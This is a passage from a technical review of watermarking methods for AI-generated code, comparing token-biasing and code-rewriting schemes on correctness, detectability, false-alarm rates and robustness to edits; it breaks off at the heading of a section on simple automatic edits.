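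In C++, SWEET lowered pass@1 only from 29.4% to 29.0%. In Java, it lowered pass@1 from 31.5% to 22.6%, and the green list lowered it to 9.5%. Detection was best on ClassEval, where the model writes whole Python classes and the human solutions average 352 tokens. SWEET detected 92% of the generated classes there, and the share of problems solved within five attempts fell from 14% to 13%. That test used a version of StarCoder trained to follow instructions, whose token predictions had much lower entropy than the original model's. The researchers therefore had to lower the entropy threshold to 0.2 or less, and they tried biases as large as 20, which multiply a green token's weight by almost 500 million.

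### Distortion-free marks need random sampling

Lee and colleagues also tested EXP-EDIT, a distortion-free watermark whose detector tolerates insertions and deletions. On HumanEval, pass@1 was essentially unchanged, at 33.6% with the watermark and 33.4% without it. But the detection AUROC was 0.489, which is no better than guessing.

The failure occurred because the researchers, like most people who generate code, used a low "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The software divides each logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 10% and 90% at a temperature of 1, then at 0.2, the setting in this experiment, the less likely token's chance falls to about 1 in 59,000, and the entropy of the choice drops from 0.47 bits to 0.0003. That leaves a distortion-free watermark almost no randomness to replace.

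When the researchers raised the temperature to 1, EXP-EDIT's AUROC on HumanEval rose to 0.733, and it detected 43% of the generated programs with a false positive rate below 5%. Pass@1 fell to 19.3%. Unmarked code scored 18.3% at the same temperature, so the drop came from the random sampling rather than the watermark. A provider could raise the temperature to make the watermark easier to detect, but users would lose over 40% of the working solutions.

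More randomness doesn't always improve detection, either. With the more certain model on ClassEval, EXP-EDIT's AUROC was only 0.513 at a temperature of 1. At the lower temperature, the share of problems solved within five attempts rose from 14% to 21% with the watermark, although a distortion-free watermark shouldn't change that share on average. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the particular random key.

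More recent tests of SynthID-Text gave a similar result. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, the distortion-free version had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57 on code from two models, and 0.78 and 0.82 on prose, where the texts were longer. When the marked and unmarked runs started from the same random seed, 25–31% of the marked code samples were identical to their unmarked counterparts, which developers would welcome but which makes the watermark impossible to detect in those samples.

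### Giving uncertain tokens more weight

SWEET's detector counts a token just above the threshold as much as one with dozens of plausible alternatives. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, proposed a detector called EWD that weights each token by its entropy. The generator uses the ordinary green list, so EWD can't reduce the damage to the code. Each token's weight W is its spike entropy minus the lowest possible value, and the score is

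z′ = (W_green − γΣW) / √(γ(1−γ)ΣW²)

where W_green is the total weight of the green tokens. Suppose a 57-token function has 16 free tokens, all green, and 41 nearly forced tokens, half of them green. If every token counts equally, the score is 2.1. If the free tokens have a weight of 1 and the others 0.1, it is 3.95.

Discarding tokens below an entropy threshold gives part of this benefit. Lee and colleagues prove that with γ = 0.5 the average score is at least √N × (αS − 1), where N is the number of tokens counted, S is their average spike entropy, and α = e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ). Lu and colleagues model a low-entropy text of 200 tokens with S = 0.608. With δ = 2, the bound is 1.0 when every token is counted. SWEET keeps only 24 of the tokens, but their average spike entropy is 0.82, which raises the bound to 2.2. About 2.3% of unmarked texts score above 2. With that cut-off, Lu and colleagues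 calculate that the plain count would miss 84% of watermarked texts like this one, SWEET's count 42% and EWD 33%.

They then compared the three detectors on code that StarCoder wrote using the green list. The table shows how much of this code each detector caught at two false positive rates.

| Detector | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 5% | MBPP, 1% | MBPP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green-token count | 33.1% | 41.4% | 11.5% | 34.8% |
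| SWEET's count | 45.5% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| EWD | 46.6% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 74.4% |

All three methods detected at least 98.5% of watermarked news articles and basketball reports at a false positive rate of 1%, but at the same rate even EWD missed more than half of the watermarked code on HumanEval.

The detectors that use entropy also had the original prompt, which a teacher who set the assignment would have but most other people wouldn't. On MBPP, Lu and colleagues replaced it with a generic request for a solution. Judging by the scores they report, EWD then caught about 45% of the code at a 5% false positive rate, down from 74%, and SWEET's detector about 43%, down from 65%. Both still caught more than the plain count, which stayed at 35% because it doesn't use the prompt.

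### Detection without the original model

SWEET and EWD both need a language model for detection, and a provider may not want to share its own with outside auditors. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, replaced it with a much smaller network:

1. The software converts the model's tokens back into ordinary text and encodes this for a small embedding model, which represents a passage as a list of numbers.
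2. A small classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the next token's entropy is above or below a threshold.
3. The generator marks the tokens that the classifier expects to be uncertain, and the detector counts the same ones.

The software also searches for a suitable threshold for each sample, starting high and lowering it in steps of 0.3 until a step marks a larger share of the tokens but produces fewer green tokens.

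The embedding model and classifier together have 130 million parameters, less than 1% of StarCoder's 15.5 billion. On HumanEval, Invisible Entropy had an AUROC of 0.941 and caught 78.7% of the generated code at false positive rates below 5%. EWD with the full StarCoder model had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 78.0%. SWEET caught only 61.5% when its detector used a one-billion-parameter relative of StarCoder.

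The results were worse on MBPP, where Invisible Entropy detected 53.4% and EWD with the full model detected 67.8%. Gu and colleagues had trained the classifier on MBPP, which should, if anything, have given it an advantage. The saving also did not improve code quality. Pass@1 was 29.4% on HumanEval and 30.1% on MBPP, compared with 33.4% and 37.8% for unmarked code.

### STONE leaves syntax alone

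All these methods assume that uncertain tokens are the safest to change. Kim, Park and Han (2025) dispute this in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, published at EACL 2026. They sorted the tokens of Python programs by type and measured their entropy with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, another open model. Keywords such as `if`, `for` and `return` had the highest average entropy, so a scheme that marks uncertain tokens can change a program's logic.

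Their scheme, STONE, therefore ignores entropy and marks only tokens that aren't part of the syntax. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It draws a candidate token from the model's ordinary probabilities.
2. If the candidate is a keyword, operator, delimiter, type name or whitespace, it leaves the probabilities alone.
3. Otherwise, it builds a green list and adds δ to the logit of every green token.
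4. It draws the final token from the resulting probabilities.

The detector skips syntax tokens and counts green tokens among the rest. It needs only a list of syntax tokens, so it took 4.6 seconds to check the HumanEval+ solutions, compared with 34.7 seconds for SWEET's detector.

Drawing twice makes the protection incomplete because the final token can differ from the candidate. If the candidate is a variable name, the bias also applies to green keywords, and the second draw may pick one of them. If the candidate is a keyword, the second draw may pick a variable name that has had no bias but that the detector still counts. This second error happens a quarter of the time when a keyword and a variable name are equally likely. Both problems are worst at the uncertain keywords that motivated the design.

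Kim and colleagues compared the schemes on two Python benchmarks with extra tests and on C++ and Java versions of HumanEval. Their only results for unmarked code are for Python and appear in an appendix. The table shows pass@1, with AUROC in brackets.

| Benchmark | Unmarked | Green list | SWEET | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 57.1% | 49.9% (0.831) | 50.2% (0.867) | 57.1% (0.982) |
| HumanEval+ | 59.5% | 57.3% (0.523) | 57.4% (0.710) | 58.7% (0.777) |
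| C++ | not reported | 57.6% (0.621) | 58.4% (0.641) | 62.2% (0.729) |
| Java | not reported | 38.7% (0.546) | 41.3% (0.580) | 44.5% (0.721) |

STONE did best on every benchmark, and on MBPP+ it matched the unmarked model. But detection was weak on the other three benchmarks, where Kim and colleagues used a bias of 0.5, compared with 1.0 on MBPP+. At 0.5, even a completely free token is green only 62% of the time, so the mark does little harm to the code but is hard to detect. The C++ and Java results have no unmarked baseline, so they show that STONE did less damage than its rivals but not how much damage it did.

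The excellent detection on MBPP+ is hard to explain. Human solutions there average 40 tokens, compared with 188 on HumanEval+, and shorter programs should be harder to detect. With a bias of 1, 40 tokens would give an AUROC of about 0.98 only if the model had a free choice at practically every token. The model may have written much longer answers than the humans did, since generating them took about eight seconds per problem on both benchmarks.

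Kim and colleagues also combine their measurements in a single score, STEM, which is a weighted average of three numbers:

- correctness, measured by pass@1
- detectability, measured by AUROC
- imperceptibility, which is 1 minus the relative change in perplexity (how surprising another language model finds the code)

With equal weights, STONE scores 0.781 on HumanEval+, SWEET 0.754 and the green list 0.694. This score gives half credit for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than random guessing. Unmarked code with such a detector would score (0.595 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.698, slightly higher than the green list.

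### Whether entropy is really a poor guide

Kim and colleagues' own analysis suggests that uncertain keywords are a fairly small part of SWEET's problem. On HumanEval+, 12.6% of the tokens SWEET selected were syntax, and fewer than a tenth of those were keywords, so keywords made up only about 1% of the selected tokens. About half of the syntax tokens were delimiters, and more than a third were whitespace. Lee and colleagues had found a much higher share with StarCoder, where keywords made up 12% to 20% of the tokens above the threshold, depending on the threshold they chose. The two studies used different models and classified tokens differently, and neither count shows how many of these tokens caused a failure.

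Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, divided tokens into just two groups and found that names and literal values had higher average entropy than syntax. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because brackets, operators and whitespace are usually predictable and lower the syntax average. Entropy seems to be a reasonable rough guide that fails at some important tokens. He and colleagues found the decisive tokens mostly at the start of a line, where one would expect a hard-to-predict keyword.

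Yu and colleagues' own scheme still marks syntax tokens. It uses the programming language's grammar to work out which tokens could legally come next, and adds the bias only to the green tokens among them. Names and literals get twice the bias of syntax tokens and twice the weight in detection. Checking the grammar slows generation by about 14%.

They compared it with six other schemes at a false positive rate of 1%. Each scheme can trade correctness for detectability, so they varied its strength and averaged its F1 score over a range of pass@1 that all the schemes covered. F1 combines the share of AI-written samples caught with the share of flags that are correct. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval, their scheme scored 0.811, SWEET 0.784, EWD 0.771, the plain green list 0.745, SynthID-Text 0.702 and STONE 0.666.

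STONE's last place contrasts sharply with Kim and colleagues' results. STONE's scores on the Python benchmarks are all close to 0.667, the score a detector gets by flagging everything when half the samples are AI-written. The detector may therefore have picked up almost no signal in the rerun, because of either the scheme itself or the way Yu and colleagues ran it. SWEET's advantage depended on how the software picked tokens. Under beam search, which tracks several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, the plain green list scored 0.832 and SWEET 0.742.

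CodeIP, a scheme that uses grammar and can carry a multi-bit payload, performed even less consistently. It came second in that HumanEval comparison with ordinary sampling, scoring 0.805. When Kim and colleagues ran it with their model, its AUROC was above 0.94 on all four benchmarks, but pass@1 fell to 9.3% on MBPP+, 1.8% on HumanEval+ and zero in C++. Rankings evidently depend heavily on the model and settings.

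### SWaRL teaches the model to mark its own code

The other schemes change how the software picks tokens and leave the model itself alone. Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWaRL*, instead trained a model to write code that a particular detector recognises. For each training problem, the model writes up to four solutions and receives a reward for each:

R = 0.4 × detector score + 0.6 × share of tests passed − 0.05 × drift from the original model

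Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. At regular intervals, the researchers also retrain the detector, a small classifier, to distinguish the model's latest output from other code.

The SWaRL experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HumanEval, SWaRL reached a pass@1 of 58.2%, compared with 55.2% for the unmarked model, 42.0% for SWEET and 30.8% for the green list. On MBPP, SWaRL reached 53.4%, compared with 52.5% for the unmarked model and 35.5% for SWEET.

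SWaRL's training rewarded the model for passing tests, and the unmarked model had no such training, so the results don't show that the watermark improves the code. A fair comparison would use an unmarked model trained with the same rewards except the detector score. SWaRL's pass rate could be lower than that model's.

SWaRL's detection was good on MBPP, with an AUROC of 0.908, but weaker on HumanEval, at 0.725 compared with SWEET's 0.798. SWaRL also has no random key for calculating a false-alarm rate. Its detector is trained to recognise patterns in one model's code, much as a stylistic detector is, but the model is also trained to make those patterns stronger.

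SWEET lost 24% of the working solutions on HumanEval in Javidnia and colleagues' experiment, compared with 2.4% in the original experiment by its designers, Lee and colleagues. Javidnia and colleagues used a single setting (γ = 0.25 and δ = 3), while Lee and colleagues reported the best result from many settings. A provider can't retune a watermark for every problem, so users may experience something closer to the larger loss, at least with a small model.

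### What a stable pass rate can hide

SWEET lowered the HumanEval score from 33.4% to 32.6%, a net loss of about one of the 164 problems, but the watermark may have changed more results than that, for example by breaking ten solutions and repairing nine. Comparing results problem by problem would not be enough to isolate its effect, because two unmarked runs also differ. Researchers would have to show that marked and unmarked solutions differ in behaviour more often than two unmarked solutions do.

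A solution that passes a benchmark's tests may still be wrong. Javidnia and colleagues' unmarked model had a pass@1 of 55.2% with HumanEval's original tests and 48.8% with the enlarged set, which suggests that about one in nine of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. The experiments on SWEET, EWD and Invisible Entropy used only the original tests. A program with a clumsy variable name or a misleading comment would also pass any of these tests, as long as it returned the right values.

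The problems also differ from most professional programming. Each requires only a short function or a single standalone class, so the model has more freedom than it would in an existing project. Longer output would make the watermark easier to detect but would also give it more chances to break the code. Javidnia and colleagues list marking whole repositories as future work. Newer schemes such as *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) and *SynMark* (2026) focus more on surviving edits, but SynMark's tests still use HumanEval.

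SWEET, EWD, STONE, Invisible Entropy and SWaRL were tested on models with 1.5 to 15.5 billion parameters, which are much weaker than current coding assistants. Biasing a stronger model's token choices would probably break fewer of its programs, but because those choices are more predictable, the watermark would also be harder to detect. The tests on these small models don't show how the two effects would balance out.

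Many of the headline detection rates also allow up to 5% false positives, which could mean accusing as many as one honest student in 20. Benchmarks this small can't measure much stricter rates directly. HumanEval has one human solution per problem, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.6%, and confirming a rate of one in 1,000 would take thousands of human programs. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) does report detection at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, and counts only programs that pass their tests. Failing programs often repeat the same code or text at the end, which makes the watermark look easier to detect than it is in working code.

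## Experiments on marks placed in names, layout and equivalent code

Programmers hid marks in software long before language models wrote code, mainly to prove that a pirated copy was theirs. A static watermark sits in the program file itself. In *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe one scheme that stores the owner's bits in the order of a compiled program's functions, and another that stores them in a dummy method added to a Java program. Ten functions can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, which is enough to store 21 bits.

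A dynamic watermark appears only while the program runs. The owner triggers a hidden branch or an unusual internal state and reads the mark from the result. Both approaches suit compiled software, which hardly anyone reads, but are poorly suited to AI-written source code. A fragment often can't run on its own, and Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *MATRIX* that developers would notice dummy code in a file they can read.

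Some watermarks are added by rewriting code after a model has generated it as usual. For parts the program needs anyway, such as names and loops, separate software chooses between forms that are supposed to mean the same thing. This doesn't change the model's token probabilities, so it works on any model's output.

### Four bits in a ten-line function

The following function adds up the cost of an order and skips items that have no price yet.

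```python
def order_total(prices, amounts):
    """Return the cost of an order in cents."""
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices):
        price = prices[i]
        if price is not None:
            total += price * amounts[i]
        i += 1
    return total
```

Suppose the secret key gives these meanings to four of the choices in it:

| Place in the code | Form for 0 | Form for 1 |
|---|---|---|
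| Name of the running total | `total` | `result` |
| Name of the current price | `price` | `cost` |
| Loop | `while` with a counter | `for` over a range |
| Multiplication | price first | amount first |

To store the message 1011, the software picks `result`, `price`, a `for` loop and the amount first:

```python
def order_total(prices, amounts):
    """Return the cost of an order in cents."""
    result = 0
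    for i in range(len(prices)):
        price = prices[i]
        if price is not None:
            result += amounts[i] * price
    return result
```

The detector parses this version, finds the same four places and looks up each form in the table, which gives 1, 0, 1 and 1. It must find the places in the right order without relying on anything the mark may have changed. Sorting the variables by name would fail, for example, because the mark has changed one of the names. Nie and colleagues solve this by undoing every possible renaming before sorting.

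Four bits can identify one of 16 models, but every function built like this decodes to some message, even if nobody marked it. The unmarked version above decodes to 0000. An unmarked function matches a given message one time in 16, averaged over keys. With a particular key, the match rate can be much higher, because programmers don't choose evenly between `total` and `result`.

### When names are not free

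The two names in the example are safe to change because nothing outside the function uses them. Changing the names in its first line is riskier because other files may depend on the function's name and parameter names, as with `mean_above`.

Some published watermarks change function or parameter names that other code may rely on. RoSeMary, the scheme Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design*, changed `get_closest_vowel(word)` to `getClosestVowel(dates)`. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) changed `check_prime(num_val)` to `check_prime(NumVal)`. They say the marked version produces identical output for all inputs, but the call `check_prime(num_val=7)` would now raise an error.

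Programs can also look up names as text while they run, which programmers call reflection. An online shop might keep "order_total" in a settings file and use it to find the function with that name. A renaming tool that follows the structure of the code won't change the settings file, so the lookup will fail if the tool renames the function. Renaming can also cause problems for fields that a program saves or sends to other programs. If a program saves an object's `unit_price` under that name and a watermark changes the field to `UnitPrice`, the new version may be unable to read the old files. A compiler will usually miss both problems.

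Local names are nearly always safe to change. In Python, however, `print(f"{total=}")` prints the variable's name as well as its value, so renaming the variable changes the output. A new name can also clash with an existing one. One of Nie and colleagues' marks capitalises the first letter of a variable, so `n` becomes `N`. If the function also reads a constant called `N`, it will get the wrong value unless the software checks for clashes.

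In *PromptMark*, Fahad, Fuad and Sakib (2026) have the model itself choose marked names. They acknowledge that renaming can break public interfaces and limit the marks to kinds of names they consider safe, but these include the names of functions, classes, parameters and attributes. Marking these names is safe in new code that nothing else uses yet, but much less safe in an existing project.

### When layout is not free

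Compilers ignore most spaces, blank lines and comments, so these seem the easiest places for a mark. In Python, however, indentation affects what the code does. If `i += 1` in the first version of `order_total` moved four spaces to the right, it would run only for items with a price, and the loop would never get past the first item without one. The indentation can be any width as long as it is consistent within each block. Spaces at the end of a line are usually harmless, but inside a triple-quoted string they are part of the data. Some comments are instructions to other tools, such as `# type: ignore`, which makes a type checker skip a line.

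Automatic formatters remove most of the remaining freedom in layout. RoSeMary can store bits in redundant brackets around conditions, but Black, a popular Python formatter, also removes many of these.

Choi and colleagues don't use spacing to carry their marks. Their software reads the syntax tree, the parsed structure of the program, which contains no layout. It apparently also generates the marked file from that tree with Python's `ast.unparse`, which they cite as the reason the result always parses. The tree doesn't contain comments either, so the marked file will lose all of them, including any licence notice at the top, unless other software restores them.

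### When equivalent code is not equivalent

Choi and colleagues store bits in eight pairs of code forms that they describe as equivalent, though most of the pairs have exceptions. The pairs are typical of this kind of watermark, and the table lists six of them.

| Form for 0 | Form for 1 | When the two can differ |
|---|---|---|
| `x = x + 1` | `x += 1` | If `x` is a list and the program adds another list, the second form also changes every other variable that refers to the same list |
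| `a + b` | `b + a` | Strings and lists join in the opposite order |
| `a < b` | `b > a` | If `a` and `b` are function calls, the calls happen in the opposite order |
| `[]` | `list()` | The program has used `list` as a variable name |
| `x == None` | `x is None` | Some types, such as NumPy arrays, define their own meaning of `==` |
| Loop with `append` | List comprehension | After an ordinary loop, later code can still read the loop variable |

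Nearly all these exceptions depend on the types of the values, which Python programs don't have to declare. A tool given only `a + b` can't determine whether the code is adding prices or joining a first name to a surname.

Evaluation order matters whenever an expression does more than compute a value. If `next(digits)` takes the next digit from a stream, then `next(digits) < next(digits)` checks whether the first digit is smaller than the second, but the swapped version, `next(digits) > next(digits)`, checks whether it is larger. Order also matters when one condition guards another. In `i < len(prices) and prices[i] is not None`, the left side stops Python from reading past the end of the list. If the two sides are swapped, the program crashes when `i` is past the end.

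Swapping two ordinary numbers in a floating-point sum or product doesn't change the result, but regrouping three can, because the computer rounds after each step. For example, Python gives 0.6000000000000001 for `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` and 0.6 for `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1`.

Even the choice of loop in the four-bit example can affect how the program runs. The `while` version checks the length of `prices` on every pass, and the `for` version checks it once. If another part of the program adds an item during the loop, only the `while` version will process it. The `while` version is also slower in Python because the interpreter has to update the counter on each pass. The delay rarely matters for a shopping basket, but it could push a long calculation past a time limit.

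### What tests, compilers and proofs can establish

No general tool can catch all such mistakes, because it would have to decide whether any two programs behave the same. Suppose a tool could do that. Take any program P that prints nothing, and write two functions, one that returns 0 and one that runs P, ignores the result and then returns 0. They behave the same only if P eventually stops, so the tool could work out whether any such program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. If one existed, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction.

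Particular rewrites can still be proved safe. A programmer can prove once that swapping the operands of `a + b` is safe if both values are integers and reading them has no side effects. The watermarking software then only has to check those conditions each time. Proofs can also cover much more than a single rewrite. The C compiler CompCert comes with a computer-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. But the conditions often depend on the rest of the project, and a watermarking tool may have access to only one function. Yang and colleagues judged strict checking infeasible on such fragments or too resource-intensive, so they used tests.

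Compilers can help check that renaming a local variable has not changed a program's behavior. Two versions of a C function that compile to identical machine code behave identically, and renaming a local variable normally does not change the machine code if debugging information is left out. Python's compiled instructions also refer to local variables by number. Compiling without errors is much weaker evidence that two versions are equivalent, because it shows only that the new version is a valid program.

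Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, provide some of the better test evidence that code can be rewritten without changing its behaviour, which they define to include errors, effects on the outside world and whether the program ever stops. They needed such rewrites to test whether superficial changes to a codebase confuse AI coding agents. They used 14, including swapped operands, reversed comparisons and new names for local variables, and applied each wherever it fitted in three large Python projects. The projects had about 43,000 tests between them, and every test had the same outcome as before. As they acknowledge, this isn't a proof, because the tests don't cover everything.

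In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) took 39 rewrites meant to preserve behaviour from four publications, checked up to 20 rewritten functions by hand for each, and found that 23 of the rewrites changed what the code did. The error rate depends heavily on how carefully the rewriting software is written. Yang and colleagues ran three toolkits on Java solutions that passed their tests. When each rewrite was applied on its own, 99.95% of the results from their own toolkit still passed, compared with 81% from a toolkit called NatGen. Their toolkit edits the syntax tree, whereas NatGen edits the sequence of tokens, which makes it easier to change the wrong part of the code.

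### How five schemes place their marks

**SrcMarker**, by Yang and colleagues, watermarks C, C++, Java and JavaScript code. A neural network takes a function and a four-bit message, then selects a replacement variable name and a combination of rewrites. There are ten kinds of rewrite, such as switching between `for` and `while` loops or between `i++` and `i += 1`. Separate software applies the changes to the syntax tree, so a renamed variable changes everywhere it occurs. A decoder recovers the message from the resulting code. The researchers train the network and decoder together, so nobody has to decide in advance which name stands for which bits. In theory the rewrites allow 4,096 combinations, but many functions have no loop to convert or no condition to split. The average function in their main Java collection allowed only 18, barely enough to encode four bits without variable renaming.

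**RoSeMary** uses the same basic design with CodeT5, a larger network already trained on millions of pieces of code. Zhang and colleagues also let the owner prove to an outside arbitrator that the hidden signature matches the code without disclosing the signature, using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. Producing a proof takes about seven seconds, and checking it about 0.12 seconds. This partly answers the complaint that outsiders have to take the provider's word for a result, but the arbitrator still has to trust whoever set up the system.

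**MATRIX** changes code using written rewriting rules. Each place where a rule could apply has a state of 0 or 1. The owner's secret is a set of equations, such as one requiring the first, third and fourth states to add up to an odd number. The message determines which sums must be odd. The software picks a random solution, so the same message can produce different code each time, and an outsider who collects many samples has trouble working out the rules. Organisations can share the rewriting rules and keep separate equations. Nie and colleagues place the mark in both the names and the structure, and either is enough for detection. This helps if one is damaged, but it also gives unmarked code two chances to match.

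**The spread-spectrum scheme** of Choi and colleagues carries the most information, with 24 bits that encode a four-character identifier such as "gpt4" at six bits per character. A variable carries two bits through its naming style, which can be `num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` or `NUM_VAL`. Each pair of equivalent forms carries one bit. The software adds at least eight bits for error correction and uses the key to scatter the resulting bits over the file. Longer files repeat bits in several places, and the detector takes a majority vote. Files with just enough room for the shortest version averaged 41 lines, so the scheme suits whole files rather than short functions.

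**PromptMark** doesn't rewrite finished code. It is meant for closed models, where outsiders can change only the prompt:

1. The software takes the 10 to 12 most common first letters of names in human-written Python, and a secret key picks some of them as a green list.
2. A prompt asks the model to start names and comments with green letters, and not to mention the rule.
3. The software runs the tests and counts the green letters. If either result is too poor, it adds feedback to the prompt and the model tries again.

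The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It compares the share of green initials with the share in human-written code, which is about 52–62%. PromptMark has no payload beyond the presence of the mark, though a provider could give each model its own key. Detection also requires a fair number of names. If 57% of initials are normally green, eight names will all have green initials by chance 1.1% of the time, so even when every initial is green, it takes at least nine names to bring that probability below 1%.

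### How well the programs and the marks came through

| Scheme | Payload | Programs that still work | Detection in unedited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SrcMarker | 4 bits per function | 97.6–98.0% of human solutions | 96.0–99.4% of bits correct |
| RoSeMary | 4 bits per function | 95.1–97.6% of working Python programs | AUROC 0.97 |
| MATRIX | 2 or 4 message bits, sent as 4 or 7 | Pass rate fell by 0–0.14 points | 99.2% of marked programs on average |
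| Spread-spectrum | 24 bits per file | Not tested | All 1,750 identifiers recovered |
| PromptMark | None | 88.9–96.8% passed all tests | AUROC 0.93–0.99 |

These figures come from different programs and tests, so they can't be used to rank the schemes. They do suggest that careful rewriting breaks fewer programs than strongly biasing the model's choice of tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, SWEET kept 82.5% of the working HumanEval programs, while RoSeMary and SrcMarker both kept 95.1%. Schemes designed for prose did very poorly on code. When Yang and colleagues adapted one called AWT, none of its marked programs passed.

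Still, a tool that breaks 5% of working programs would be a nuisance in a code editor. Yang and colleagues attribute most of SrcMarker's failures to corner cases in its rewrites and renaming. MATRIX came closest to keeping every program working. The pass rate of GPT-4's solutions didn't change on HumanEval or MBPP, and it fell from 68.01% to 67.87% on APPS, a larger set of problems. But many programs were too short to hold the longer marks. In one comparison, only 70 of GPT-4's solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems could hold a four-bit codeword.

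The spread-spectrum scheme has not yet been shown to be safe. Choi and colleagues checked that all the marked files parsed and describe this as confirming that the renamed code is functionally correct, but a program that joins its strings in the wrong order can also parse.

PromptMark's pass rates are hard to interpret for a different reason. On MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 64.8% of the problems without a watermark and 96.8% with one. PromptMark runs the tests and asks the model for corrections, which would improve any model's score, but an earlier version without that feedback also passed 98%. The watermarking prompt tells the model to use the function name that the tests expect, so the unmarked programs may have failed partly because of wrong names. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower with the watermark (94.0%) than without it (96.3%), even though it could try again when using the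 watermark.

The four-bit schemes give weak evidence from a single function. Zhang and colleagues report an average z-score of 1.92 for one function, which they count as significant at the 5% level. But four random bits all match by chance 6.25% of the time, so one function can never reach that level, and the usual z-score formula is a poor approximation for so few bits. Five marked functions give 20 bits and much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues combined functions in the same way and wrongly recognised a mark in 0.94% of unmarked projects.

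The false alarm rate can also depend on which message the owner chose. Choi and colleagues built a Python version of SrcMarker and ran it on unmarked files. The false alarm rate averaged the expected 6.25% over all 16 messages, but it was 27.6% for the worst message.

Choi and colleagues calculate a false alarm rate of one in 16.8 million for their scheme. They found no false alarms in 1,750 files, but a sample of that size can rule out only rates above about 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that the choices in unmarked code are random. Under the scheme's rules, a file that used `num_val` style and the form that encodes 0 everywhere would always decode to "aaaa", so no provider should register that identifier.

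PromptMark detected 96.7% of Gemini's MBPP programs at a false positive rate of 1%, and 64% of Claude's HumanEval programs. Fahad and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to HumanEval solutions having fewer names and comments to mark. All these results are for unedited code, whereas newer schemes such as *RoCoMark* (2026) are designed mainly to survive a rewrite by another model.

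### How natural the names look

The published examples give a better idea of readability than most of the scores do.

| Scheme | Original name | Marked name |
|---|---|---|
| SrcMarker | `pos` | `circular` |
| RoSeMary | `word` | `dates` |
| RoSeMary | `i` | `item` |
| MATRIX | `factorial` | `Factorial_val` |
| Spread-spectrum | `num_val` | `NumVal` |

SrcMarker's `circular` and RoSeMary's `dates` are the worst of these names because they mislead. `circular` is a counter, and `dates` is a word that the function searches for a vowel. RoSeMary's `item` is arguably better than the original `i`. `Factorial_val` is ugly but keeps its meaning, and `NumVal` keeps its meaning too, although Python programmers usually reserve that style for classes. The spread-spectrum scheme also lengthens short names, for example from `n` to `n_count`, and reverses comparisons, so `num_val <= 1` becomes `1 >= NumVal`.

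Yang and colleagues measured naturalness partly through code search. They gave a search model a description of each function and recorded how high it ranked the right function. SrcMarker lowered the average score by only 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the right function always comes first. But bad names barely affect this score. In a separate test on Java, they randomly replaced every variable name in the marked code, and the score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

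Fahad and colleagues used only the parts of CodeBLEU that compare a program's syntax tree and data flow with those of a reference solution. Those parts largely ignore variable names, so PromptMark's stable scores barely measure the quality of its names. The researchers noticed that names often looked forced when the green list was fixed, so they switched to common first letters. PromptMark's names probably still read better than SrcMarker's, because the model has information about the code's purpose when it generates them.

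Odd code may also be harder for AI tools to work on later. When Mahmud and colleagues ran coding agents on rewritten projects, the share of issues the agents fixed fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and costs rose by up to 22.9%. Most of the drops were smaller, and only 6 of the 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark showed a statistically significant drop. The rewrites also included dead code meant to mislead the agents, so a watermark that only changes names and operand order would probably do less harm.

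More natural names would make the marks harder to detect. `Factorial_val` helps detection because hardly anyone would write it by accident. A scheme that chose only between `total` and `result` would be easy to read, but unmarked code would often match it by chance, so the detector would need many more names to distinguish marked code from unmarked code.

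## Tests of whether marks survive editing and rewriting

Generated code rarely stays as the model wrote it. Formatters change its layout, developers rename variables and delete comments, and coding assistants rewrite whole functions. These edits can weaken a watermark even if the developer doesn't know it is there.

### How one changed name affects its neighbours

In a green-list scheme, the key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens are green. When a developer renames a variable, the new name may be red, and the tokens just after it may change colour because their green lists now depend on different text. The name `total` appears three times in the `mean_above` function. If each green list depends on one preceding token, renaming `total` changes how the detector scores six tokens. SynthID-Text uses the last four tokens, so the same edit would affect about 13, counting each word,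 symbol and line break as one token.

Tokens affected by an edit are green about as often as tokens in unmarked text, so the score falls in proportion to their number. If a function has a score of z = 6 and an edit affects 40% of its tokens, the score drops to about 3.6, below the usual threshold of 4. Adding unmarked code also lowers the score, because the new tokens add noise but no signal. If a developer lengthens the same function by half with unmarked code, z falls to about 4.9 even if every original token keeps its colour.

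A longer context makes the watermark more fragile. If random edits replace 10% of the tokens, about 81% of positions keep their original score with a one-token context, and about 59% do with a four-token context.

Rewriting watermarks don't depend on neighbouring tokens, but their detectors have to find the marked places in the right order. A new statement can add a place in the middle of that order and shift all the later ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but none of their 17 tests adds or deletes a statement, although developers often do both.

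### Simple automatic edits

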